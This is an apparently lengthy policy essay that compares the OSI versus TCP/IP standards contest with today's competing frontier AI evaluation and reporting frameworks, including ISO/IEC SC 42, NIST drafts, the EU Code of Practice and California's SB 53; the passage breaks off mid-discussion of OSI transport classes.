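# The OSI versus TCP/IP standards contest as a precedent for frontier AI evaluation and reporting standards

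## The protocol contest and why it is cited for AI

From the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, two families of protocols competed to become the world standard for computer networks. International committees wrote one, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), and most governments backed it. Researchers funded by the US Defense Department built the other, TCP/IP, which won and still carries Internet traffic. Engineers and historians have argued ever since about why TCP/IP won.

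People who work on AI policy have recently begun to cite the contest too. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, also has competing sets of rules. Some cover evaluation, which means structured tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do, and what its safeguards stop it from doing. Others cover reporting, and set out what a developer must disclose about its tests, safeguards and incidents, and to whom. If the contest between OSI and TCP/IP followed a general pattern, it might show how the one over AI rules will end.

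### Computers that could not exchange data

A network protocol is a set of rules for how data is formatted and how machines exchange it. Two computers joined by a wire share only a stream of ones and zeros, so their designers have to agree on many small details, though nearly any choice works if both computers use it. These details include where in the stream the address begins and how long it is, which number stands for the letter A, how the receiver signals that something went missing, and how long the sender waits before trying again.

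In the 1970s each manufacturer settled these questions for its own machines. IBM introduced its Systems Network Architecture in 1974. The Computer History Museum describes it as a proprietary design that linked mainframes to devices such as teleprinters and displays, and only later to other computers. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) also had a proprietary system, DECnet. A company that bought from both makers owned two networks with no rules in common. *The Internet That Wasn't* (Russell, 2013) recounts that General Motors had dozens of plants and hundreds of suppliers in roughly this position.

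Research networks had the same trouble. McKenzie's *INWG and the Conception of the Internet* lists the ones he knew of in 1972: the US military's ARPANET with 29 nodes, a one-node network at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, and a French project, Cyclades, that was just starting. All of them used packet switching, which cuts a message into blocks, sends each block separately and reassembles them on arrival, whereas a telephone exchange reserves a whole channel for each call. But the ARPANET's first protocol assumed one uniform network. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) explains that the protocol failed once the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, began to build radio and satellite networks with different packet sizes, delays and ways of breaking down.

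Engineers also disagreed about how packets should travel. With a virtual circuit, the network first sets up a path between two computers, then delivers all the packets along it in order. A datagram is a packet that carries its destination address and travels independently. The network does not guarantee that datagrams will arrive or stay in order, so the computers at the two ends check for this. Louis Pouzin, who led Cyclades, designed the datagram approach. IBM and the European telephone monopolies preferred virtual circuits. Russell thinks their reasons were largely commercial, since virtual circuits preserved the routines of their existing businesses and they were anxious to protect the revenues.

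### What TCP/IP and OSI are

TCP/IP is a suite of protocols named after its two central members. When someone sends an e-mail from one university to another, TCP, the Transmission Control Protocol, cuts the message into numbered pieces on the sender's machine. IP, the Internet Protocol, adds the destination's address to each piece, forming a packet. Every machine along the way reads that address and passes the packet one step closer, without any information about the message or the kind of network beyond the next link. At the destination, TCP puts the pieces back in order and has any missing ones sent again. Any network that can carry IP packets can therefore join, whether it runs over cable, radio or satellite.

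OSI was a much bigger undertaking than TCP/IP. It consisted of a reference model, which divides the work of communication into seven layers, and the protocols that committees then wrote for those layers. Copper cable belongs to layer 1, the transport of data to layer 4, and applications such as e-mail and file transfer to layer 7. TCP/IP is usually described as having only four layers. The computer engineers and the telephone engineers could not agree on whether to use datagrams or virtual circuits, so OSI offered both as options, which made it larger and more complicated. OSI's protocols did not work with those of TCP/IP, so a machine that supported only one set could not exchange data with a machine that supported only the other.

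### The contest, from 1975 to the mid-1990s

The first attempt at a common standard brought together people who later took opposite sides. In 1972 researchers from the United States, Britain and France formed the International Network Working Group, chaired by the American computer scientist Vint Cerf. By 1975 they had agreed on a protocol based on datagrams and submitted it to CCITT, the standards committee of the telephone authorities, which rejected it as too risky and untested. Pouzin said the committee's members did not mind packet switching "as long as it looks just like circuit switching". A year later CCITT published its own standard, X.25, which used virtual circuits. CCITT's objection that the datagram protocol was untested is easy to forget, because most retellings attribute the demand for tested designs to the Internet's side.

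Bitterly disappointed, Cerf resigned the chair, left Stanford and joined Bob Kahn at ARPA. The two had published their own design in 1974, drawing on Pouzin's datagrams, and could now develop it with a small community of ARPA contractors, away from the international committees. Many of their former colleagues took the same ideas to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a non-governmental body with committees for a wide range of industries. In 1977 representatives of the British computer industry proposed an ISO committee on network standards. ISO agreed and chose Charles Bachman, an American database expert, to lead it. OSI later became known for bureaucracy, but the proposal that started it was meant partly to open the market to competitors of IBM and the telephone monopolies.

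TCP/IP reached users first. The Defense Department published it as a standard in 1980, and on 1 January 1983 ARPA stopped supporting the old ARPANET protocol, so contractors who wanted to stay connected had to switch. OSI's reference model became an international standard in 1984 (May 1983 in Russell's timeline). OSI was still mostly a plan at that point, and its standards for transport, e-mail, directories and other functions came later.

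OSI still looked like the certain winner for the rest of the decade. IBM, DEC and Honeywell invested heavily in it, and DEC moved DECnet over to it in 1987. The European Economic Community and governments across Europe, North America and Asia supported it. Even the US government, which had paid for TCP/IP, planned to switch to OSI and wrote it into its purchasing rules in 1988. Backing OSI was reasonable, because the Internet was a research network whose managers kept commercial traffic off the subsidised backbone until 1992. The market at stake had also become large, with US revenues from computer communications growing from $46 million in 1970 to $4.9 billion in 1988.

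OSI lacked products that worked when people needed them. In 1989 Brian Carpenter, an OSI advocate who ran networking services, gave a talk titled "Is OSI Too Late?" and received a standing ovation. In *Quantifying OSI*, Carpenter (2026) objects to the idea that OSI was never more than vapourware. He writes that it seemed well specified and ready for manufacturers by the mid-1980s, and that the disappointment came around 1989, when experiments at the LEP particle collider needed it and it was not fit for use. TCP/IP took its place. Two years later Pouzin, a veteran of the contest, observed that governments and companies always recommended OSI, while anyone who had to connect different makes of computer found it quicker to buy products based on TCP.

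OSI lost to TCP/IP gradually. In the early 1990s, many of the ISO committees working on OSI coordinated by e-mail that ran over TCP/IP, according to Bucknall and colleagues. In July 1992, some of the Internet's leaders recommended that the community consider certain OSI protocols to overcome limits in the Internet's addressing scheme, and the assembled engineers revolted. The World Wide Web's growth after 1993 made replacing TCP/IP practically impossible, and government requirements for OSI faded.

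Accounts differ on when the contest ended. Landweber (2015), a computer scientist on the winning side, says in *Untold Internet* that the Internet had won by 1990, while Russell puts the end of OSI in the mid-1990s. The date affects the explanation for TCP/IP's win. By 1990 TCP/IP was a research network whose backbone did not yet admit commercial traffic, but if the contest lasted until the mid-1990s, the Web and the paying customers it attracted had some part in the result.

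### Formal standards, de facto standards and the problems they solve

OSI was a formal standard, meaning a document agreed by consensus and approved by a recognised standards body. Such bodies write and approve standards by set procedures, and include ISO, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the home of CCITT's successor. A de facto standard is a practice or specification that becomes the norm because people use it, regardless of who approved it. By the mid-1990s TCP/IP was the usual example.

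The two labels describe where a standard gets its authority, and they overlap more than the story suggests. X.25 had CCITT's approval, but telephone companies also built working networks on it. A government department backed TCP/IP from the start, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has looked after it since 1986. The IETF has procedures too, though governments hold no seats there.

A second distinction matters more for AI, and it concerns what a standard is for. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *International "Standards" and International Governance*, sort standards by the kind of problem they address. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, apply the scheme to AI and list four problems:

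- Technological interconnection. Two stretches of railway track with different gauges do not make a line that a train can use.
- Transactions. Firms that share a standard contract can skip the bargaining over each clause. They could do business without it, only more slowly.
- Physical externalities. A factory that pollutes a river harms people downstream who have no say in how it runs, and a limit on discharges protects them.
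- Policy externalities. One jurisdiction's rules change what happens in another. Companies often follow European Union rules even for customers elsewhere, a pattern with the name "Brussels Effect".

A difference in incentives, which Abbott and Snidal take from game theory, underlies the list. Interconnection is a coordination problem. Suppose two railway companies each prefer a different gauge. If they match, the company whose gauge prevails gains 2 and the other gains 1; if they do not match, neither gains anything. They may quarrel for years over which gauge to use. But once one company has laid its track and will not change it, the other does best to adopt the same gauge, so nobody has to force it to.

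Pollution has the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two factories share a river, and a filter costs its owner 3 but makes the river worth 2 more to each factory. If both fit filters, each gains 4 and pays 3, so each comes out ahead by 1. If neither does, each gets 0. But whatever the other factory does, a factory gains only 2 from its own filter and pays 3 for it. Left alone, neither will fit one, and even if they agree that both should, each has a reason to cheat.

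OSI and TCP/IP were interoperability standards, which let separately made systems work together, so each adopter gains when others adopt. Standards for frontier AI evaluation are mostly safety standards, which are meant to limit harm to people other than the adopter. A developer that tests whether its model could help someone make a weapon pays for the test and for any delay to the product, while most of the people the test protects are strangers. Roberts and Ziosi find that most work on AI standards has addressed externalities, and that companies usually adopt such standards only under pressure from regulators or customers, or out of concern for their reputation, whereas they adopt interconnection standards with little prompting.

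That claim is a little too strong for AI as a whole, since AI agents now need common ways to connect to other software. It is also incomplete for evaluation. A developer that sells in twenty countries would much rather run one set of tests and file one report than twenty of each, and to that extent it benefits from a common standard. But it may also want the tests to be easy.

### Who draws the comparison, and for what

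In July 2025, Benjamin Faveri, Craig Shank, Richard Whitt and Philip Dawson brought the contest into the debate over AI rules with *Learning from Past Successes and Failures to Guide AI Interoperability*. Their concern was regulatory interoperability, by which they mean enough overlap between the rules of different jurisdictions that a company working in several of them does not face conflicting demands. They examine the histories of nanomaterial measurement, European environmental data, telecommunications since the telegraph, and the Internet. From the Internet's history they conclude that OSI relied on formal, top-down procedure while TCP/IP succeeded through "rough consensus and running code", an IETF motto. Running code means a working implementation of a specification, offered as evidence that the specification is sound.

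Faveri, Shank and colleagues go further towards testing and reporting in the full study, *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2025), which followed that November. They praise the Internet's "hourglass" shape, in which many kinds of applications above and physical networks below meet in one narrow layer, IP. They suggest that AI governance could use a similar common core, for instance for risk assessment or tracking accountability, which each jurisdiction would then adapt. But they also give a different account of why TCP/IP won, writing that the US government's adoption of IP in its own networks and its purchasing power helped IP win "merits aside". If that is right, the motto explains less of TCP/IP's success than they assume in drawing their lesson.

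Bucknall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, compare the Internet's protocols with protocols for AI agents, which are AI systems that act through other software. Their main example is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024 to give agents a single format for calling outside tools. Its competitor OpenAI adopted MCP within months. This is the closest of the parallels, because MCP does for agents and tools roughly what TCP/IP did for computers of different makes. Bucknall and colleagues mainly warn that security is hard to add late and that a few companies control the protocol. But they also tell policymakers to accept that de facto standards can come from outside the traditional bodies, and say that those who stick to formal procedure risk "being outcompeted by more nimble, industry-led efforts".

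They acknowledge limits to the comparison. The Internet's protocols were built with public money over decades, while companies built the agent protocols in months, possibly as commercial assets. MCP also grew much faster, reaching more than 70,000 servers about 15 months after its launch, while the Internet took roughly two decades to reach a similar number of hosts. They do not discuss geopolitics.

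Cerf himself draws the parallel in *What Lessons Can We Learn from the Internet for AI/ML Evolution?*, written with Mallik Tatipamula of the telecommunications company Ericsson and published in Communications of the ACM. They argue that TCP/IP beat OSI because it was lightweight, pragmatic and easy to deploy anywhere, and that AI needs an equivalent of the IETF. Here too, the proposed standards would mostly cover how agents, models and tools connect.

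The people who cite the contest mostly want interoperability, of software or of law. Applying it to frontier AI evaluation is a further step, but a natural one. Abdu and Jacobs point out in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that many policy proposals already treat evaluations as a regulatory instrument. Accounts of the contest also disagree about why TCP/IP won. Cerf and Tatipamula credit simplicity. Landweber blames cumbersome committees, but adds that two US agencies consistently supported the Internet. Russell thinks OSI's openness ruined it, because anyone with an interest, including an interest in delay, had the right to take part. Each explanation would have different implications for AI. A government that credits simplicity might not intervene in evaluation standards, while one that credits purchasing power might use its own purchasing to promote them.

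### The argument in premises

Written out in full, the argument from precedent to AI runs like this:

1. In the 1980s there were two rival standards for the same job, one formal (OSI) and one not (TCP/IP).
2. TCP/IP was deployed first, and it worked.
3. Users chose it.
4. The formal standard faded, in spite of its official backing.
5. Standards for frontier AI evaluation and reporting resemble network standards in whatever respects brought this about.
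6. Therefore the contest among AI evaluation standards will end the same way, with victory for whatever developers put to use first; or, in another version, it should end that way, and governments should not stand in its path.

The first four premises are historical, and they are true with some qualifications. There were more than two rivals, since IBM's proprietary system dominated large companies for decades. TCP/IP had proved itself on research networks, where most of its users were. Premise 3 is the weakest of the four. ARPA's contractors did not really choose TCP/IP in January 1983, because the alternative was disconnection. Later users did choose it, including computer managers who could install it at no charge, but research subsidies did much to make it free.

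The argument depends mostly on premise 5, which those who cite the contest rarely spell out. It cannot be judged as a single claim, because "whatever respects brought this about" might refer to the drafting procedure, the working code, the number of existing users, the government money or some mixture, and the AI case may match the old one in only some of these. The two cases also differ in who chooses the standard. A company that picked a bad network protocol in 1988 had to use a bad network. Abdu and Jacobs note that AI developers themselves do much to design and promote the evaluations of AI, so the likely early adopters of a test are the firms that have to pass it.

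The advice needs more support than the prediction, because it requires not only that the old mechanisms operate again but also that the winning standard be good enough. Winning did not guarantee that even for networks. TCP/IP's designers gave security a low priority, and its users had security problems for decades as a result. Wide adoption of an interoperability standard is at least some evidence of quality, because people seldom keep using a network that fails to connect them. Wide adoption of a safety test is weaker evidence, because a test that misses a danger causes its adopters no trouble until the harm occurs.

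## The rival frameworks for testing frontier AI and reporting the results

OSI and TCP/IP did the same job, so a buyer had to prefer one or pay for both. At least nine bodies now publish standards or frameworks for frontier AI, but these are less clearly alternatives to each other. Some concern how a company organises its work on AI, such as who approves a release. Others describe how to run a test or set rules for reporting. A company can adopt one document of each kind without contradiction, much as a computer can use one protocol for e-mail and another for the cable. Two documents are rivals only if they do the same job and adopting one makes it harder to adopt the other.

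### How a company manages its AI work

Most formal standards on AI come from SC 42, a subcommittee that ISO and the IEC have run jointly since 2017. ISO lists the American National Standards Institute as the subcommittee's secretariat. SC 42's liaison organisations include the OECD, the European Commission and MLCommons, an industry group that builds AI benchmarks. *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, counts 44 published SC 42 standards in July 2026 and 48 more in preparation.

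ISO/IEC 42001, the best known of these standards, was published in 2023 and covers how a company manages its AI. A company that follows it writes an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks of its AI systems, chooses controls and audits itself periodically. An outside auditor can then certify the company, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the auditors. Amazon's cloud business obtained a certificate in November 2024 and Anthropic in January 2025. The standard has to suit both a bank with a chatbot and a company training frontier models, so it contains no test of what a model can do and sets no level of danger at which development should stop. Two developers could therefore both hold certificates even if one would release a model that the other would withhold.

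The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. By the Luxembourg count, it has published 18 documents and is preparing 35 more. The committee is also tasked with considering SC 42's standards for adoption in Europe, but it wrote its own standard for quality management, EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents this as the first harmonised standard for the EU's AI Act, which means it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as the date it enters into force.

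ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 do nearly the same job, but under ISO/IEC 42001 a company works largely from its own objectives, while EN 18286 supports the AI Act, which is meant to protect the health, safety and rights of the people a system affects. A company can be certified to one and still have work to do for the other. EN 18286 is for providers of high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or law enforcement, and the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. A frontier developer needs EN 18286 mainly if it also sells a high-risk system, so the overlap between the two standards has little to do with how anyone tests a frontier model.

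### How to run a test

SC 42's work on testing is in the ISO/IEC 42119 series. Part 2, published in November 2025, is a 34-page guide to applying an older family of software-testing standards to AI (ISO, 2025). Testers start with the system's risks and choose techniques to match. Part 3, on verification and validation, is a draft that covers formal methods, simulation and evaluation (ISO, 2026).

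Parts 7 and 8 come closest to what frontier developers do. Part 7 is about red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find out how it fails. ISO/IEC scoped it as "technology-agnostic guidance" covering terms, attack routes and the planning of an assessment. Singapore proposed Part 8, on benchmarking and red teaming for generative AI. EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) called it the first international standard of its kind and announced that SC 42 would discuss it in April at a meeting of more than 250 experts from over 35 national bodies, including those of China and the United States. Part 8 is not yet a full international standard, however. Rajah & Tann's *Singapore Puts Forward New International Standard of Testing for Generative AI Systems* gives its reference as "AWI TS", ISO's label for an approved work item intended to become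 a technical specification, which needs less consensus than a full international standard.

In the United States, test methods come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and a centre inside it, which was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that a presidential order in September directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and "SI" in its newer documents means what "AI" meant in the older ones. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, its mandate is to help industry develop voluntary standards and to lead unclassified evaluations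 of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as those relevant to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical weapons.

NIST has issued a run of drafts, each about a particular kind of test or a particular step in testing:

- AI 800-2, from January 2026, covers automated benchmark evaluations, in which software gives a model a fixed set of tasks and scores the answers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes its three parts, on choosing objectives and benchmarks, on running the evaluation, and on analysing and reporting the results.
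- AI 800-3 is about statistics. In NIST's summary, evaluators get more valid results if they state which statistical model they are using.
- AI 200-2 came out in August. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) explains that it gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations, in place of a uniform test.
- SP 2400-801, the newest, is open for comment until 22 February 2027. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), it concerns uplift, the extra ability that a person gains from using a model. Evaluators can estimate uplift by giving the same task to people with the model and people without it.

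AI 800-2 is intended for technical staff at developers, companies that deploy models, and outside evaluators. They do not have to tell NIST that they follow it, so nobody has a reliable count of adopters.

NIST's drafts also reach other countries through a network of national AI institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that the members had renamed it in December 2025, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and that Britain had become coordinator. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists ten members, not including China: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom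 and the United States.

The network finished its first guidance document, for third-party evaluators, in 2026. It covers in some detail how to make results comparable (which settings to use, how to score) and how to do elicitation, which draws out a model's full capabilities. The guidance builds openly on the NIST draft, AI 800-2. The American side intended this, since NIST (2026) said that the centre's draft had fed into the network's consensus and that the centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there. The two documents serve the same purpose, and an evaluator who follows the NIST draft has already done much of what the guidance recommends.

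Developers have their own body, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. It publishes technical reports on how its members assess dangerous capabilities, set thresholds, use outside assessors and apply safeguards. The reports are closer to frontier practice than anything SC 42 has finished, but they mostly describe a range of practices and leave the choice to each company.

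China's standards are more exact. A 2024 document on generative AI services from TC260, the national technical committee on cybersecurity standards, sets numerical pass marks, and it became the basis of a national standard in 2025. A provider must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. When people check the answers to a random sample of at least 1,000, at least 90% must be acceptable. The provider also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. Providers of public chatbots use these tests when they register with the authorities, and about 300 services had registered by the end of 2024.

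TC260's test standard is the most detailed anywhere and is in daily use, but it hardly covers the dangers that Western frameworks for frontier models are mainly about. Most of the risks on its list concern what a chatbot tells the public, including political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy. TC260's separate *AI Safety Governance Framework*, revised in September 2025, covers loss of control and help with weapons, but in general terms and without pass marks. A Chinese industry alliance had 17 companies sign safety commitments in December 2024, and Chinese experts sit on SC 42.

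### What a developer must disclose

The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the longest of the reporting frameworks. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission, which published it in July 2025 and has endorsed it, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is for developers of models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

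A developer that signs the safety chapter writes two main documents. The Safety and Security Framework explains how the developer will find, measure and limit risks across all its models, and a Model Report applies that framework to a particular model. The developer sends both to the Commission's AI Office. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI set out in July how its practices match the Code.

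The Code is detailed about process as well as disclosure. Commitment 8 requires a developer to say who inside the company holds each of four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. But more than a year after the Code appeared, the European Commission was still working out how to interpret this passage in *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which added a checklist. The AI Office has also begun asking companies for more information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, and Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

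California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, is shorter. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. The law concerns "catastrophic risk", roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

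*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the reasoning behind California's SB 53. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own risk management but makes them disclose the evidence, and public bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks. According to the report, California has yet to decide, among other things, how detailed the companies' frameworks should be. A law that leaves this open could produce either detailed working procedures or promotional material.

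The G7's Hiroshima framework is the broadest of the rival frameworks and the least detailed. In 2023 the G7 governments agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and in February 2025 the OECD opened a questionnaire based on it. The questionnaire's seven parts cover topics including risk assessment, security, the labelling of AI-made content, and research for the public good. The OECD publishes the answers without checking them. Twenty organisations had answered by April 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Japanese companies such as NTT and Fujitsu. The answers cover whole organisations, so they describe how companies say they test their models but don't give results for particular models.

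Incident reporting is developing separately. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) covers a document from NIST and two US security agencies that lists ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while a company trains or evaluates AI agents. SC 42 is drafting ISO/IEC 25870, on the data elements of an incident report. This draft is closer to an interoperability standard than almost anything else in this section, because its main benefit would be that different authorities could read the same report and combine it with others.

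### One model release under three frameworks

OpenAI's programming model GPT-5.3-Codex is a useful example, although OpenAI has since released stronger models. It came out on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, and almost immediately led to a public argument about compliance. OpenAI had also signed the EU Code and answered the Hiroshima questionnaire. OpenAI does not publish how much computation it uses for training, so the comparison below assumes that the model passed both legal thresholds.

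| Matter | EU Code | SB 53 | Hiroshima framework | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's safety framework | Full text to the AI Office; public summary where needed to deal with systemic risk | Published in full, apart from justified redactions | Answers about risk management in general | Differs mainly in form |
| Risks covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Much the same, but without manipulation | Company describes the risks it looks for | Coincides on most risks |
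| Report on this model | To the AI Office, normally before release | Public, no later than release | None | Differs in form |
| Test results | Methods, results and sample inputs and outputs | Summary of risk assessments and their results | Description of usual methods | Coincides; the EU asks for more detail |
| Reasons for releasing it | Written case that the risk is acceptable, and when it would stop being so | Framework describes how the company decides | General description | EU goes further |
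| Outside evaluators | Their reports, or an explanation if there were none | How far they took part | Whether the company uses them | Coincides |
| Serious incidents | To the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | To the state's emergency office within 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Description of procedures | Differs in deadlines and definitions |
| Risks from internal use | No separate periodic report | Regular summaries to the emergency office, by default every three months | None | California only |
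| Computation, energy and data used in training | To the authorities on request | None | Some questions about data | Mostly EU only |

One set of cybersecurity tests can meet the requirements of the EU, California and the OECD. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex "High" for cyber capability under its published safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Staff would have had to run the tests for that rating only once. The full results and a sample of the model's answers belong in the Model Report for the EU, and a summary of the results belongs in the public report for California. For the OECD, the company can describe its general method without discussing the model. None of the duties in the table would force OpenAI to break another. Where the deadlines or lists of risks differ, the company can work to the shortest deadline and test for every listed risk.

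Together, the Code and SB 53 may encourage companies to publish vaguer frameworks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model rated "High". OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, that the safeguards were for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, and that it had complied. The dispute was over the wording of a document that OpenAI had written itself. Under the Code, a company has reason to make its framework specific, because the AI Office wants to know exactly what the company will do. But if it publishes the same text in California, the state can enforce every sentence. A careful lawyer might advise writing a full version for the AI Office and a vaguer one for the public, which would satisfy both sets of rules but tell outside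 readers less.

Secrecy could cause a more direct conflict. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, describes an undisclosed federal framework for deciding which frontier models companies may release. The government answered a freedom-of-information request about it with 132 pages, which by his account revealed very little. If federal officials tested a model and forbade its developer to share the results, the developer might be unable to give the AI Office a complete Model Report. No such case is publicly known so far, but one would be hard to rule out because CAISI's mandate includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

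### Whether the frameworks are true rivals

The contest between OSI and TCP/IP is a weak parallel for the one between reporting frameworks, because the frameworks are not incompatible in the way the protocols were. A site in the 1980s could run both protocols, but that meant more software and more maintenance, and an administrator had little reason to keep maintaining the one that few others used. If OpenAI sends a report to Brussels, officials in California can still read the one on OpenAI's website. The second report takes staff time and legal advice, which is a real burden for a small developer but a minor one for a company that has just paid for a frontier training run. OpenAI and several of its competitors have taken part in all three frameworks, and nothing in the texts would force them to drop one.

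It is stronger for test methods, because results from different methods often cannot be compared. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each task in a hacking benchmark on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent. An evaluator who allows one attempt per task will report a score of about 20%. An evaluator who allows ten attempts, and counts a task as solved if any of them succeeds, will report about 89%, because the chance of failing all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Both scores are honest, but a regulator who receives 20% from one company and 89% from another cannot tell which company has the more dangerous model.

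A common evaluation method would be valuable much like a common protocol, because each result becomes more useful as more evaluators produce comparable results. The reporting frameworks do little to create one. The Code requires developers to use rigorous, up-to-date evaluations but lets them choose which ones, and SB 53 also lets them set their own thresholds. OpenAI's "High" is a grade on its own scale, while Anthropic has used numbered "AI Safety Levels", and there is no official conversion between the two.

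If there is a contest like the one between OSI and TCP/IP, it is over which test methods the reporting frameworks will eventually refer to. SB 53 already leaves room for one, because it requires a large developer to explain how its framework incorporates national standards, international standards and the industry's consensus on best practice. NIST, SC 42 and the Frontier Model Forum, respectively, are obvious candidates to supply these. For now a company can cite all three, because most of their documents are general enough to be compatible. That would change if two of them specified, say, different numbers of attempts for the same benchmark. A company could still run the test both ways, at perhaps twice the cost, but it would then have to decide which of the model's two scores to put in its summary.

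## How committees and implementers wrote their standards

SC 42, the ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, descends from the same ISO committee as the subcommittee that wrote OSI. ISO's technical committee on computing, TC 97, created the OSI subcommittee in 1977. In the mid-1980s TC 97 became JTC 1, a joint committee with the IEC that now includes SC 42. If ISO's procedures ruined OSI, they may also cause problems for SC 42's test methods. Some AI developers and government institutes instead work as the Internet engineers did, publishing a draft, trying it out and revising it.

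### Five years to approve the OSI reference model

ISO developed the reference model on which every other OSI standard depended. ISO's members are national standards bodies, such as ANSI in the United States and the British Standards Institution. Only these bodies can submit documents and vote, so companies and engineers take part through them. In March 1977 an existing subcommittee rejected the idea of OSI as "not mature enough", but a week later its parent, TC 97, approved it over the objections of the US delegation. ANSI then won the job of administering the new subcommittee, SC 16. According to History of Computer Communications' *Open System Interconnection (OSI) 1975*, an online history based on interviews, the winning argument was that the United States held too few such posts.

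The basic design of the OSI model took little time. Delegates from ten countries met in Washington for three days in early 1978, and every delegation proposed some arrangement of layers. Hubert Zimmermann, from the French delegation, wanted something in writing before everyone went home. He and a few others stayed for the evening and pasted together about twelve pages, which contained the basic elements of the final model. He recalled that they picked a scheme with seven layers because it "was not worse than the others".

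Approval took another five years, in four stages:

- Working draft. SC 16 sent its text to TC 97 in July 1979, and TC 97 approved it by the end of the year.
- Draft proposal. About 200 people came to Berlin in November 1980 to decide on the next step. The Americans argued that the model should be a technical report, which would be easier to change than a standard. Then a British delegate announced that his country's experts wanted to put the document in the waste-paper basket. By Zimmermann's account in History of Computer Communications' *ISO/OSI (Open Systems Interconnection)*, this so annoyed the people who had worked on the text that opposition collapsed. The Americans abstained and the model went through.
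- Draft international standard. TC 97 approved the text in January 1982 and sent it to ISO's full membership. History of Computer Communications gives the vote as 22 in favour and 2 against (the United States and West Germany), with one abstention.
- International standard. ISO held the result back while it tried to meet the American objections. It approved the model in History of Computer Communications' account in May 1983, and publication followed in 1984.

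ISO works by consensus, so even a vote of 22 to 2 did not settle a standard. John Larmouth, an OSI veteran, explains in Packetizer's *Organizational matters*, a 1995 chapter, that ISO considers consensus reached when "none of the major participants is extremely unhappy with the outcome". After each postal ballot, an editor had to answer every comment and change the text to win over the delegations that had voted no. The comments from a single active country were usually longer than the document itself, and large changes required another ballot. Larmouth estimated that a standard took up to four or five years to go from first registered draft to publication.

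### How OSI came to include both designs

The model that went to Berlin assumed that two computers always set up a connection before exchanging data, as the telephone authorities preferred. It did not cover datagrams ("connectionless" transmission, in OSI's vocabulary), a serious gap because the local networks then spreading through offices used them. The US National Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST, ran a datagram network and wanted the government to adopt OSI. ANSI was little help because its member companies preferred their own proprietary designs, so the Bureau turned to the European computer manufacturers' association, ECMA.

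ECMA responded by offering several classes of transport protocol, eventually five. Class 0 did very little and suited X.25, where the network already delivered packets in order. Class 4 did roughly what TCP does. SC 16 accepted all five at a meeting in Tokyo in June 1982, so the telephone authorities and the computer makers both got what they wanted. The US delegation voted no because the classes were incompatible with each other. A machine that ran class 4 over datagrams and a machine that ran class 0 over X.25 both followed OSI, but they could not exchange data without a converter.

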